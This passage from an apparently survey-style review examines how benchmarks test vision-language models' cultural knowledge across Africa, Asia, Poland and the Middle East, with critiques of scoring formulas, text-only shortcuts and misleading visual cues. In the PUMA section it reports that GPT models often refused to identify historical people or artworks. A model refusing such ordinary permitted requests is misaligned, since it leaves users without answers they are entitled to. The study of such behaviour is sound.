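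The annotators' standards explain much of this difference. Liu and colleagues' annotators checked whether questions and answers were correct, consistent and related to the concept. Schneider and colleagues' annotators also rejected questions that needed no cultural knowledge or could be answered without the picture. A figure such as "98% correct" is therefore weak evidence of how many questions test culture. GPT-4o also wrote the questions for both datasets and then got the top score on each, which risks circularity. Human checks can remove wrong answers, but they cannot add questions missing because of gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge.

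### Africa and the Arab world

Afri-MCQA has about 7,500 questions in 15 languages from 12 African countries, with each question in both a local language and English. Annotators also recorded the questions as speech, because many African languages are mainly spoken and their speakers often learn to read in another language. CVQA includes five African languages and WorldCuisines includes one, and neither has audio.

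Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 78% of the English multiple-choice questions correctly but only 38% when it had to write the answer itself. It did about as well with speech as with text. Small open models did far worse with speech, scoring between 2% and 5% on open questions spoken in African languages. Two Qwen models correctly named the language of a recording only 2% to 4% of the time, below the roughly 7% expected from guessing among 15 languages. These models failed before cultural knowledge became relevant, which a text-only benchmark would not have revealed.

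Arabic has many dialects, so a single Arabic score in a global benchmark would not show whether a model works for someone who writes in Moroccan Arabic. JEEM, by Kadaoui and colleagues (2026), tests vision-language understanding in four dialects. PALM, a text dataset by Alwajih and colleagues (2025), has instructions and responses from all 22 Arab countries, in dialects as well as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

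### Southeast Asia and the Philippines

SEA-VQA, by Urailertprasert and colleagues (2024), has 1,999 questions about eight Southeast Asian countries and draws on UNESCO's heritage collection. De Leon and colleagues counted only 69 images from the Philippines in it, covering six cultural practices. Even a regional benchmark can therefore contain very little about a country of more than 100 million people.

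Pranav, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Rice-VL*, cover 11 Southeast Asian countries with more than 28,000 questions about 7,000 images. The questions include true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open formats. They score answers with a formula called SEA-LAVE:

SEA-LAVE = (TU + CU + CI/2) / 3

TU is 1 if the answer matches the expected one, CU is 1 if it fits the cultural context, and CI is 1 if it identifies the right country. Otherwise each is 0. A model that explains a Lao ceremony correctly but places it in Thailand gets (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The half weight for the country is sensible because neighbouring countries share many customs.

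The reported scores should be treated with caution, however. The formula's maximum is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83, yet the results include 0.85 and 0.87. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was both the judge and one of the six models tested. Some score changes are also hard to believe. When the prompt mentioned a Southeast Asian setting, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.71 for Timor-Leste but fell from 0.72 to 0.49 for Thailand.

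Without the regional hint, all six models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored lowest on Timor-Leste. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.40 there and 0.82 on Thailand. An average for Asia, such as the one CultureVerse reports, would hide this difference.

Tanawpamana tests models on 499 heritage sites from the Philippine national registry. The wrong options in its easy recognition questions are other kinds of site, such as a bridge or a fort when the answer is a church, while the hard questions use sites of the same kind. The seven models tested scored between 90.0% and 99.2% on the easy questions. On the hard ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 92.9%, the next model 69.4% and the lowest 58.5%. A global benchmark with easy options could make all seven seem to recognise Philippine landmarks almost perfectly.

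De Leon and colleagues also checked whether models do worse on sites in Mindanao, the southern island group with the fewest documented sites. Average accuracy on the hard questions was 69.1% both there and elsewhere. But only 52 of the sites were in Mindanao, so models could still be up to about 8 points less accurate there. Models also probably had the best chance of learning about the sites that have usable photographs online.

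### India and Bengal

DRISHTIKON (Maji et al., 2025) is a multilingual benchmark that covers only India, so it can include more regional differences than a global benchmark can.

*Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) introduces BanglaVerse, a benchmark of Bengali culture. It has 1,152 images on nine subjects, including food, customs, politics, sport and film. Each question appears in standard Bangla, English, Hindi and Urdu, and in five regional dialects of Bangladesh.

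Dialect reduced multiple-choice accuracy slightly and the quality of free writing more. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 61.2% in standard Bangla to an average of 58.9% in the dialects, while an AI judge's rating of its captions fell from 56 to 41 out of 100. The answer options apparently help a model compensate for wording it can only partly interpret.

Sayeedi and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to produce the dialect versions, and flaws in these may explain part of the small drop of two or three points. People checked 810 items across all nine language varieties and found 92.6% flawless, so perhaps 7% of the dialect questions contain some flaw. The drop in caption quality is too large for such flaws to explain fully.

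### Poland

Poland has a large written record online and is far from the most neglected country, so it is a useful test of what global benchmarks miss even in Europe. PoVisLE has 2,366 questions, a fifth of them about the Polish language. A question may depend on a regional word for an object in the picture, or on an idiom that the picture illustrates. Models scored lowest on dialects and regional words. Accuracy in standard Polish therefore overstates how well a model would understand someone from a region with its own vocabulary.

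PoVisLE also grades spelling. It accepts "powstanie warszawskie" (the Warsaw Uprising) but rejects the same words with capital letters, because the names of such events are usually lower case in Polish. This is reasonable for a test of both language and culture, but anyone measuring only historical knowledge would have to score the answers differently.

Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote the 900 tasks in *PUMA* by hand. Of these, 300 are questions about images, and the rest test audio and documents. The best model correctly answered only 56% of the questions about Polish sounds and music, a subject that none of the seven global benchmarks covers.

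### Asking in English or in a local language

CVQA's early results showed a penalty for asking in a local language. In Afri-MCQA, the size of this penalty depends greatly on the model:

| Model | English | African languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 76.3% | −2.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 41.5% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% | 31.3% | −18.5 |

Tonja and colleagues compared these differences with those on AfriXNLI, a text-only test of whether one sentence follows from another, where models scored 13 to 47 points lower in African languages than in English. They conclude that language is a bigger obstacle than cultural knowledge. This may be right for small models, but the comparison does not establish it, because the English and African versions of an Afri-MCQA question test the same fact, so the difference between them is itself an effect of language.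 The errors that remain in English are better evidence of missing knowledge, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than a fifth of the English questions wrong.

ALM-bench is harder to interpret in this respect because its pictures and subjects change along with the language. Llama 3.2 11B scored 78.5% in English, 35.6% in Irish, 28.8% in Igbo and 17.4% in Amharic. The Amharic score reflects both the model's weak Amharic and its weak knowledge of Ethiopia.

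On BanglaVerse, six models averaged 59.4% in English, 57.4% in Bangla, 54.0% in Hindi and 50.1% in Urdu. They scored highest in English, even though the benchmark tests Bangla culture and both Hindi and Urdu have close historical links to the Bangla language. The models' familiarity with a language from training seems to matter more here than the language's closeness to the culture.

When Kołos and colleagues translated a sample of 465 PoVisLE questions from Polish into English, most of the strongest models did worse. The best one, a reasoning version of Qwen3.5-397B, lost about 7 points. Several weaker models improved, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, which gained 8.3 points. GPT-5.4 also improved, an exception among the strong models. Kołos and colleagues suggest that strong models make better use of the original wording, while weaker ones benefit from English because they were trained on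 more of it.

The strong models may also have lost points because about a quarter of the translated questions asked about Polish spelling, grammar, idioms or dialect, which English may obscure. The sample has 15 questions from each of 31 subcategories, and eight of these concern the Polish language. The models also still had to answer the open questions in Polish. Separate results for the questions about history, food and geography would show whether English also makes cultural facts harder to retrieve. Rewording questions can lower scores even without translation, as Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEnD-Vis*.

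The evidence suggests that small models often answer questions about a culture better in English than in the local language. For the strongest models, this gap is much smaller, at least in multiple-choice tests, and sometimes absent. A team that plans to use a small open model in Igbo or Amharic should therefore not rely on the model's English score.

### Scores of 2026 models

PUMA has the widest set of recent results for frontier models. The table gives the percentage of its image questions that each model answered correctly in August 2026, with GPT-4o for comparison. Each category has 100 questions, and the last column is the average of the three category scores.

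| Model | History and culture | Contemporary life | Geography and environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 83 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82 | 79 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 | 73 | 77 | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 76 | 62 | 85 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 72 | 72 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55 | 42 | 52 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51 | 40 | 51 | 47 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 41 | 39 | 48 | 43 |

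The best models have nearly doubled GPT-4o's score. With 300 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points for the leading models, so the order of the two newer Gemini models means little, as does that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5's low score for contemporary life is more informative, since it answered 85% of the geography questions correctly but only 62% of those about subjects such as film, television, sport and current politics.

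Some errors come from refusals rather than missing knowledge. Dadas and colleagues note that GPT models refused more often than others to identify people or works of art, even historical ones. Because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 may know more about Polish history than its 74% score suggests, but a user who asks it whose statue stands in a square still gets no answer if it refuses.

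PoVisLE, also from August 2026, gives a different ranking. Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning came first with 71.5%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (65.9%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (65.6%), whereas on PUMA it was 27 points behind GPT-5.5. The teams tested different GPT models, which explains part of the difference. Settings also affect the ranking. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B scored 58.3% on PoVisLE, below both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Neither ranking alone is enough to choose a model for Polish users.

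Progress on Poland also does not show that models have improved equally elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best result on Afri-MCQA, at 78%, but newer models have clearly overtaken it on PUMA. The best available system would therefore probably score above 78% on Afri-MCQA now, but how much results have improved for Hausa or Tigrinya is unknown. The low scores for Timor-Leste are even older.

### Places and topics with few questions

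The number of countries in a benchmark can give a misleading impression of its coverage. GIMMICK includes 144, but its 2,233 image questions amount to about 16 per country, and Schneider and colleagues themselves consider results for single countries uninformative. The UNESCO records behind it are also uneven:

| Region | Countries | Heritage entries | Entries per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | 23 | 149 | 6.5 |
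| Asia and the Pacific | 35 | 226 | 6.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 25 | 150 | 6.0 |
| Arab states | 18 | 76 | 4.2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 28 | 98 | 3.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 40 | 73 | 1.8 |

In GIMMICK, Sub-Saharan Africa has the most countries but the fewest entries, so a model's overall average depends much more on Europe and Asia than on Africa.

Language coverage is at least as uneven. CVQA has about 200 questions for each of its five African languages, whereas HaVQA has more than 6,000 for Hausa alone. Afri-MCQA covers 15 African languages, out of the many hundreds spoken on the continent. CVQA has only 286 questions for Bangla, one of the world's most widely spoken languages. GIMMICK and CulturalVQA use only English.

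Food is the dominant topic by number of questions. Schneider and colleagues list the sizes of 11 benchmarks, including their own, and about 97% of the items come from WorldCuisines and a smaller dataset on Chinese food. This overstates the number of distinct questions about food, because WorldCuisines repeats its material in many languages. Even so, a team that pooled the datasets without reweighting them would be testing almost only knowledge of food.

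Outside the food datasets, benchmarks typically favour topics that are easy to photograph. CultureVerse deliberately includes only tangible concepts, in 15 categories such as food, clothing, landmarks, handicrafts and animals. Rice-VL's 14 categories include architecture, clothing, drinks, food, places of worship and transport, but also marriage customs and religious practices. Neither list has an obvious category for everyday behaviour such as how people queue, divide housework or speak to a teacher.

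It is unclear which topics are hardest for models, because results differ between benchmarks. In CulturalVQA, models did well on clothing, rituals and traditions and struggled with food and drink. In GIMMICK, proprietary models answered 30% of the food questions correctly but only 8% of those about rituals. In BanglaVerse, food was the easiest of nine subjects, and film and other media the hardest. A food question can require naming a fruit or knowing which regional stew a family serves at a funeral, so the topic alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

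The national benchmarks have a different balance of topics. Only 4% of PoVisLE's questions concern cuisine, and clothing has no category of its own. It instead covers books, sport, slang, post-war history and current affairs. BanglaVerse gives politics, history and well-known personalities as many images as food. People writing a test about their own country seem to include much more of what they read, watch and argue about.

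## Whether correct answers show cultural understanding

Benchmark papers often move from a model's accuracy to a claim about what it understands. For a single question, the argument would be:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. It needed the image to do so.
3. The answer options did not give the answer away.
4. It would also have answered correctly if the question had used other words or another script.
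5. It relied on the object in question, not on a stray cue such as a flag in the background.

Conclusion: The model understands this piece of the culture.

An accuracy score establishes only premise 1. If one of the other premises is false, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model knows the culture well, although it still may.

### Answering without the image

The most direct way to test whether a model needed the image is to ask the same question without it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage* with four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six general and medical benchmarks. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing explains some of this but not most of it, since a model that scores 80% on four-option questions would keep just under a third of its score by guessing. The team also trained a small text-only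 model on public questions about chest X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to the X-rays.

*MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. It attributes these scores to questions whose wording or options leave only one plausible answer, and to questions that ask for facts a language model already knows.

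Other benchmarks depend much more on the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found that six smaller open models answered 40% to 69% of ordinary questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on a yes-or-no test fell from 94% to 50% without the image, because it then answered "no" to every question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that the image added 77 percentage points on a document benchmark but only about 1 point on a medical benchmark.

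The same paper reports that for 46% of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This kind of count can exaggerate how many questions can be answered without the image, because any of the five models may guess correctly. If five models guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance that at least one would be right is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵).

An image-free test can also understate the problem, because a VLM may fail without the image even when the text gives the answer away. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA did worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model it is built on. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they told models that the image was missing and asked them to guess. It seems sensible to run a text-only language model as well, and to test with and without that instruction.

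At least three teams have tested models on cultural questions with the images removed. Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Not Truly Multilingual*, wrote 1,000 four-option questions about images for PuMVR, a benchmark on Punjabi culture. On the 375 questions they used for evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the images and 74.1% without them, keeping about four-fifths of its accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model, scored 68.0% with the images and 40.8% without them.

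The other two teams used the test to improve their questions. Kołos and colleagues rewrote or removed PoVisLE questions that models could answer from the text, then repeated the test on the finished benchmark and concluded that models could not solve it from the text alone. For *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) discarded questions that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both answered correctly without the image. This filter is fairly lenient, because a question stays in even if one of the two models can answer it without the image.

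CVQA relied on contributors to spot questions that could be answered without the image. People probably catch the obvious cases, but Asadi and colleagues argue that they miss hidden patterns linking a benchmark's questions to its answers.

A model that knows the words can also answer the multiple-choice question about the sofreh without the picture, because the wrong options are a rug (gabbeh), a garment (chador) and a woven fabric (termeh). This takes knowledge of Iranian culture, but it is not evidence that the model would recognise a sofreh, which is what a user with a photograph needs.

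Whether a question needs the image also depends on the model. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,500 pictures that contradict common expectations, with customs and culture as one of six categories. A picture of an Iranian family eating at a high table would qualify. They first ask each model every question without the image and exclude the ones it answers correctly. On the rest, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer with the picture as without it 26% of the time. A cultural benchmark made up only of typical scenes would not detect this, because the expected answer would usually be correct.

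### What the options give away

Multiple-choice questions can be much easier than open ones, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 78% and 38% on Tonja and colleagues' Afri-MCQA showed.

Random guessing explains little of this 40-point difference. Suppose the model knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed among four options for the rest:

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.78, so k ≈ 0.71

Guessing would then account for only about 7 points, so the other 33 must come from something else. The model may recognise a name that it cannot produce, rule out the wrong options, or write correct open answers that do not match the reference. Only the last of these would mean that the open score is too low.

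*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that models do better when they can choose from a list of answers. GPT-5 identified 92.7% of the dishes in WorldCuisines when it had a list, but at most 58% of the items in the paper's own set of dishes, clothes and musical instruments, where it had to produce the name. The objects differ, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

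Kołos and colleagues tested their answer options by showing models the image and the options without the question. If models still chose correctly more than about 60% of the time, the team replaced the wrong options with more plausible ones, added options or made the question open-ended. They also presented the options in rotated orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it in every order. A model that always picks the first option therefore gets no credit, and one that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit for a four-option question.

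Rotating the answer options does not prevent a model from eliminating bad ones, since "kimono" is as easy to rule out in fourth place as in first. More than a third of PoVisLE's questions are also yes-or-no, and models answer these only once and can guess correctly half the time.

### Accepting a false description

Mousi and colleagues replace multiple-choice options with separate statements. Their benchmark, M²CQA, has 9,990 items from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each item pairs an image with one true statement and two false but plausible ones, and the model judges each statement on its own. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements describe a ceremonial sword for dances and a hunting knife. A multiple-choice test only requires a model to rate the khanjar as more likely than the alternatives, while this format also requires it to reject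 them.

The team measures failure with the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR), which is the share of items where a model accepts at least one false statement, among those where it accepted the true one:

CFHR = (share with true statement right − share with all three right) / share with true statement right

The table gives results for direct true-or-false answers. Fanar-Oryx and AIN are Arabic-focused models, and the dialect rows average the results for Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. The last column is calculated from the other two.

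| Model | Language | True statement right | CFHR | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | English | 93% | 10% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Dialects | 88% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | English | 94% | 19% | 76% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Dialects | 93% | 32% | 63% |
| Fanar-Oryx | English | 94% | 12% | 83% |
| Fanar-Oryx | Dialects | 71% | 15% | 60% |
| AIN | English | 93% | 14% | 80% |
| AIN | Dialects | 97% | 79% | 20% |

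AIN has the best score on true statements in dialect but by far the worst result overall. Random guessing would give a CFHR of 75%, so AIN's 97% mostly reflects a tendency to answer "true". In dialect, Fanar-Oryx has a low CFHR partly because it rejects many statements, including true ones. The share of items with all three judgements right is easier to interpret than either CFHR or the score on true statements alone.

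Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Two people who checked a sample of the statements agreed on whether the image supported them only 77.5% of the time. One item states that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a biryani. Qwen3-VL-32B identified the star anise but answered "false" on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asia. The benchmark counts this as an error, although the model rejected only the claim about Middle Eastern cooking.

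Whether a model reasons before it answers or explains afterwards also affects the results, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model. Mousi and colleagues conclude that reasoning first makes a model accept more false statements. AIN fits this conclusion, with a CFHR in standard Arabic of 66% when it reasoned first and 35% when it answered first. But Gemma-3-27B did best when it reasoned first, in English, standard Arabic and dialect.

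### One language in three scripts

Someone who knows a fact should be able to answer a question about it in any script they can read. Punjabi is written in Gurmukhi in India, in the Perso-Arabic script Shahmukhi in Pakistan, and often in Roman letters online and in the diaspora. Singh and colleagues put every PuMVR question into all three scripts and tested ten models. They define a model's script consistency rate as the share of questions it answers correctly in all three.

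GPT-4o scored 90.9% in Gurmukhi and about 87% in each of the other two scripts, but it answered the same question correctly in all three scripts only 78.1% of the time. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy varied by 16 percentage points between scripts, and its consistency rate was 27.5%. Eight of the ten models did best in Gurmukhi.

These failures probably reflect difficulty reading the script more than a lack of cultural knowledge. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by almost 12 points between Gurmukhi and Roman script without images, and differences between scripts remained when images were added. A person who cannot read Shahmukhi may still know a lot about Punjabi weddings. But the error affects a user in Lahore whatever its cause, and a "Punjabi" score based only on Gurmukhi would be too high.

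About 95% of PuMVR's images are AI-generated. This should not affect the comparison between scripts much, because each question uses the same image in all three scripts. But it makes the absolute scores less certain.

### BLEnD-Vis: one fact in three formats

BLEnD-Vis goes further and changes both the wording and the medium. Tan and colleagues selected 313 question templates from BLEnD about things that a picture can show, such as foods and sports, and kept its 16 regions. Each fact appears in three multiple-choice formats:

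- The original text names a region and asks for the thing, such as a popular snack.
- The reworded text names the thing and asks for the region.
- The image version shows a generated picture, calls it something like "this food", and asks for the region.

Twelve VLMs averaged 53.97% on the original text, 52.03% on the reworded text and 69.82% with images. They answered both the reworded and image versions correctly in 42.19% of cases.

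Rewording appears to make little difference on average, but it raises accuracy for some models and countries and lowers it for others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9 points, while three weaker models improved. Average accuracy rose from 65% to 77% for the United States and fell from 49% to 35% for North Korea. When models have to name a region, they seem to default to familiar ones.

The reworded question is also not a true paraphrase, because someone may know that a dish is Algerian without knowing which dish Algerians usually eat at a festival. A drop in accuracy could mean the model's knowledge is fragile, or just that it has learned one of these facts and not the other.

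Tan and colleagues interpret the 42.19% as a sign that models struggle to be consistent between text and images. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve, does not fit this description well. It answered 63.36% of the reworded text questions and 92.01% of the image questions correctly. It could therefore have answered both correctly at most 63.36% of the time, and it did so 60.83% of the time. When it answered the text question correctly, it also answered the image question correctly 96% of the time.

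The published figures are enough to work out where each model falls short:

| Model | Both right | Only text right | Only image right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 2.5% | 31.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1% | 3.0% | 38.8% | 12.1% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 37.2% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 24.9% | 24.5% | 21.1% | 29.5% |
| Mean of 12 models | 42.2% | 9.8% | 27.6% | 20.3% |

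GPT-4o got at least one of the two answers wrong in 39.2% of cases. Its text answer was wrong in 36.7% of cases, and only its picture answer was wrong in the other 2.5%, so its main weakness is text knowledge rather than inconsistency. DeepSeek-VL2-small is inconsistent, because it got the picture answer wrong for half of the facts it knew in text. Tan and colleagues also report how often a model's two answers match. For GPT-4o this is 66.29%, exactly the sum of the "both right" and "both wrong" columns, so the measure seems to count cases where the answers are both right or both wrong, even if two wrong answers differ.

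Surprisingly, GPT-4o could identify the region of almost a third of these items from a picture but not from their names. This may be because a picture contains more information. Many countries have rice pudding, for example, but a picture may show a topping that is typical of one of them. A more worrying possibility is that the pictures contain clues to the region that are unrelated to the item. Tan and colleagues generated the pictures with prompts that included the region, so the image model could have added local architecture, crockery or lettering.

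On 100 facts, three VLMs averaged 74.67% with generated images and 76.33% with real photographs that annotators found through web searches. The generated images were therefore no easier, which is some evidence against the image generator adding cues that reveal the region. But the annotators chose photographs that best represented each concept, and a typical photograph of a Greek dish may well include a blue-and-white tablecloth. Both sets could therefore reveal the region to a similar degree. Testing the same objects on a plain background would show whether the models rely on such cues.

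### Flags, landmarks and mixed tables

Irawan and colleagues test how stray cues affect VLMs by adding misleading ones to pictures. Their benchmark, ConfusedTourist, has 243 objects: 181 dishes, 38 items of traditional clothing and 24 musical instruments. The paper reports 57 countries but lists only 53. They paste a small flag, a landmark or both into the corners of each picture, or have an image model place the object in a scene with these cues. The cues come from another country, either near the object's own or far from it. The VLM then has to name the object and its country of origin.

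Accuracy fell by an average of 8.43 percentage points with pasted cues and 17.34 with generated scenes. Flags lowered accuracy much more than landmarks did. The table shows how often five of the 14 model settings named the right country with pasted cues.

| Model | No added cue | Landmark, nearby country | Flag, distant country | Flag, nearby country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 49.8% |
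| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 57.8% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 55.0% | 63.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.1% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 38.4% | 10.4% | 8.1% |

When a picture included a nearby country's flag, Gemini 2.5 Pro named that country in 82% of its wrong answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 94%. The stronger models mostly ignored a distant country's flag but often followed a nearby one, perhaps because neighbouring countries have similar dishes and clothes and the models used the flag to choose between them.

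Irawan and colleagues report no significant benefit from reasoning, but their figures for GPT-5 suggest that it helps, at least with flags. A nearby flag lowered GPT-5's score by 17 points with high reasoning and by 28 with minimal reasoning.

Relying on a flag can be reasonable, since a flag on a real food stall usually indicates where the food comes from, and a person unsure of the dish might rely on it too. The reliance is a more serious problem for ordinary benchmarks, where cues and correct answers nearly always match, so one cannot tell from the score whether the model recognised the dish.

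ConfusedTourist also doesn't show how much of the damage comes from culture, because any added object might distract a model and an image generator might alter the dish itself. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) has better controls. It removes the backgrounds from photos of dishes, 247 in all from 30 countries, and uses them to produce about 23,000 images under four conditions: the dish alone, with a second dish, with a street or landmark behind it, and with both.

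Kim and colleagues added a second dish or a background to images of food and asked ten models for the original dish's country of origin. On average, a second dish made little difference, but a background lowered accuracy by about 14 points. Across both kinds of addition, 15% of predictions moved to the added item's country and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. Models did best when the dish and its surroundings came from the same country and worst when they came from different continents.

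As a control, the team repeated the experiment with neutral objects (an apple, a car, a pair of scissors and a teddy bear), but plotted the results only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cultural distractors generally led to similar or lower accuracy and less consistent answers than the neutral objects did. This supports the view that culture, not just clutter, causes part of the drop. But these objects are a fairer control for a second dish than for a street background, which had the largest effect. A neutral background, such as a plain kitchen, would be a better comparison for that condition.

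A smaller test with 100 real photographs of several dishes had similar results. Models were most accurate when the dishes came from the same culture, less accurate when shown a crop of one dish, and least accurate when the dishes came from different cultures. The surroundings therefore improve accuracy in a photograph of one culture's food but reduce it when cultures are mixed, such as in a picture of a buffet or of dinner in an immigrant household.

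Irawan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore the surroundings helped in some cases but not in others. Kim and colleagues tried this with Ovis2.5-9B, a small open model, and its accuracy on dishes with backgrounds rose only from 5.7% to 6.0%. Fine-tuning it on mixed images raised its accuracy to only 8.6%.

### What a sound item needs

A team could fix the sofreh question by using four photographs of spreads, one each for a wedding, the new year, the winter solstice and an everyday meal, and asking "What is this spread for?" about each. The answer options would be the same four occasions every time.

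Each of the four options is correct for one of the four photographs, so a model can't work out the answer from the question and options alone. A model that always gave the same answer without seeing the images would be right one time in four. If it only gets credit for answering correctly on all four photographs, random guessing succeeds once in 256 attempts. The model also has to reject "wedding" for the three photographs where it is wrong, which covers much of what Mousi and colleagues test with false statements.

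Some further checks would cover the remaining premises:

- **Wording:** Ask the question in at least two ways, in Persian as well as English, and in Persian written with Roman letters. Report how often all versions are right beside the accuracy on each, so that readers can tell weak knowledge from inconsistency.
- **Format:** Ask an open version too, and accept all the names and spellings that Iranians use.
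- **Stray cues:** Crop or replace the background, and compare a misleading cultural background with a neutral one. A bride in the frame would make the wedding photograph too easy.
- **One claim at a time:** Avoid statements like the one about star anise, where a model can be right about the picture and still lose the point.

Iranians should answer the same questions under the same conditions. If they confuse the winter and new-year spreads in one close-up out of ten, the errors are partly due to the photographs, and the same mistake should not lower a model's score for cultural understanding.

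## Social norms and cultural meaning in images

A VLM that names every dish on a sofreh may still miss that a guest shouldn't be standing on the cloth, or that the mirror and candlesticks make it a wedding spread. Spotting the guest's mistake requires understanding norms, which means judging whether people in a given culture would find the behaviour in a scene acceptable. Recognising the wedding requires interpreting what an object, symbol or artwork means to the people who use it. Both abilities are harder to test than naming dishes because the reference answer is itself a judgement or an interpretation, so the score depends more on who supplied it.

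### Paired images in NormViz

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada et al., 2026) tests models' understanding of social norms with pairs of images that differ in one culturally relevant detail. In a Japanese pair, a guest gives a ceramic plate decorated with either four koi or three. The plate with four is offensive because "shi", one Japanese word for four, sounds like the word for death, while the plate with three is unremarkable. A model that relies only on the gift or the Japanese setting would give both images the same answer and fail.

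The team built the benchmark in five steps:

1. **Collecting norms.** Three text benchmarks supplied 7,463 statements about 16 countries. Over three-quarters came from NormAd, the etiquette test.
2. **Keeping what a picture can show.** GPT-4o scored each norm for visibility. "Remain humble" fails, and so does a rule that the bride's family gives the tea set, because a picture rarely shows whose family it is.
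3. **Making the images.** One model generated scenes, another edited single details (such as turning a red envelope yellow), and a search of web images added photographs. Only 7.2% of the final pairs are real photographs.
4. **Asking people from each country.** The team recruited 212 annotators online and sought three judgements for each of 8,456 pairs. Annotators labelled each image appropriate, inappropriate or benign (neither meaningful nor offensive). They also checked the image against its description and confirmed that both images concerned the same norm.
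5. **Filtering.** A pair stayed in if it passed these checks, most of its annotators agreed on the labels, and the two labels differed. This left 3,272 pairs, about 39% of those annotated.

A VLM then sees one image at a time, is told the country, and picks one of three labels. It gets credit only if it labels both images in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score about 11% (1/3 × 1/3). The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four models got right when given the images alone, the images with a written description, or the description alone.

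| Model | Image | Image and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. All four did best with text alone, so part of the difficulty is seeing the relevant detail in the image. But even GPT-5.2 got fewer than half the pairs right from text, and Yerukola and colleagues therefore conclude that reasoning about norms is the biggest obstacle.

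That conclusion may be too strong, because the labels are hard to apply. Nearly 64% of the pairs contrast an appropriate image with a benign one. Annotators chose between "appropriate" and "benign", but the models' first option is "Culturally Meaningful/Significant". Holding chopsticks correctly is appropriate without being especially significant, so a model could understand the custom and still pick the wrong label.

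The team's training experiment gives another reason for doubt. Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 14.9% to 27.7% after training on about 64,000 generated images, although the team had removed the benchmark's norms from the training data. The model can't have learned many of the tested customs this way, so some of the gain probably came from learning how the labels work.

The results for inappropriate behaviour are more worrying for users, because someone who asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to check a gift or a gesture would often get no warning. The model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a 0-to-100 scale, was 58.7 for appropriate behaviour but only 13.8 for inappropriate behaviour.

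### What happens to contested norms

The team required agreement so that the benchmark would contain norms that most people in a country share. This makes contested norms less likely to appear. The team also discarded some pairs because they had poor images, showed two different norms or received the same label twice.

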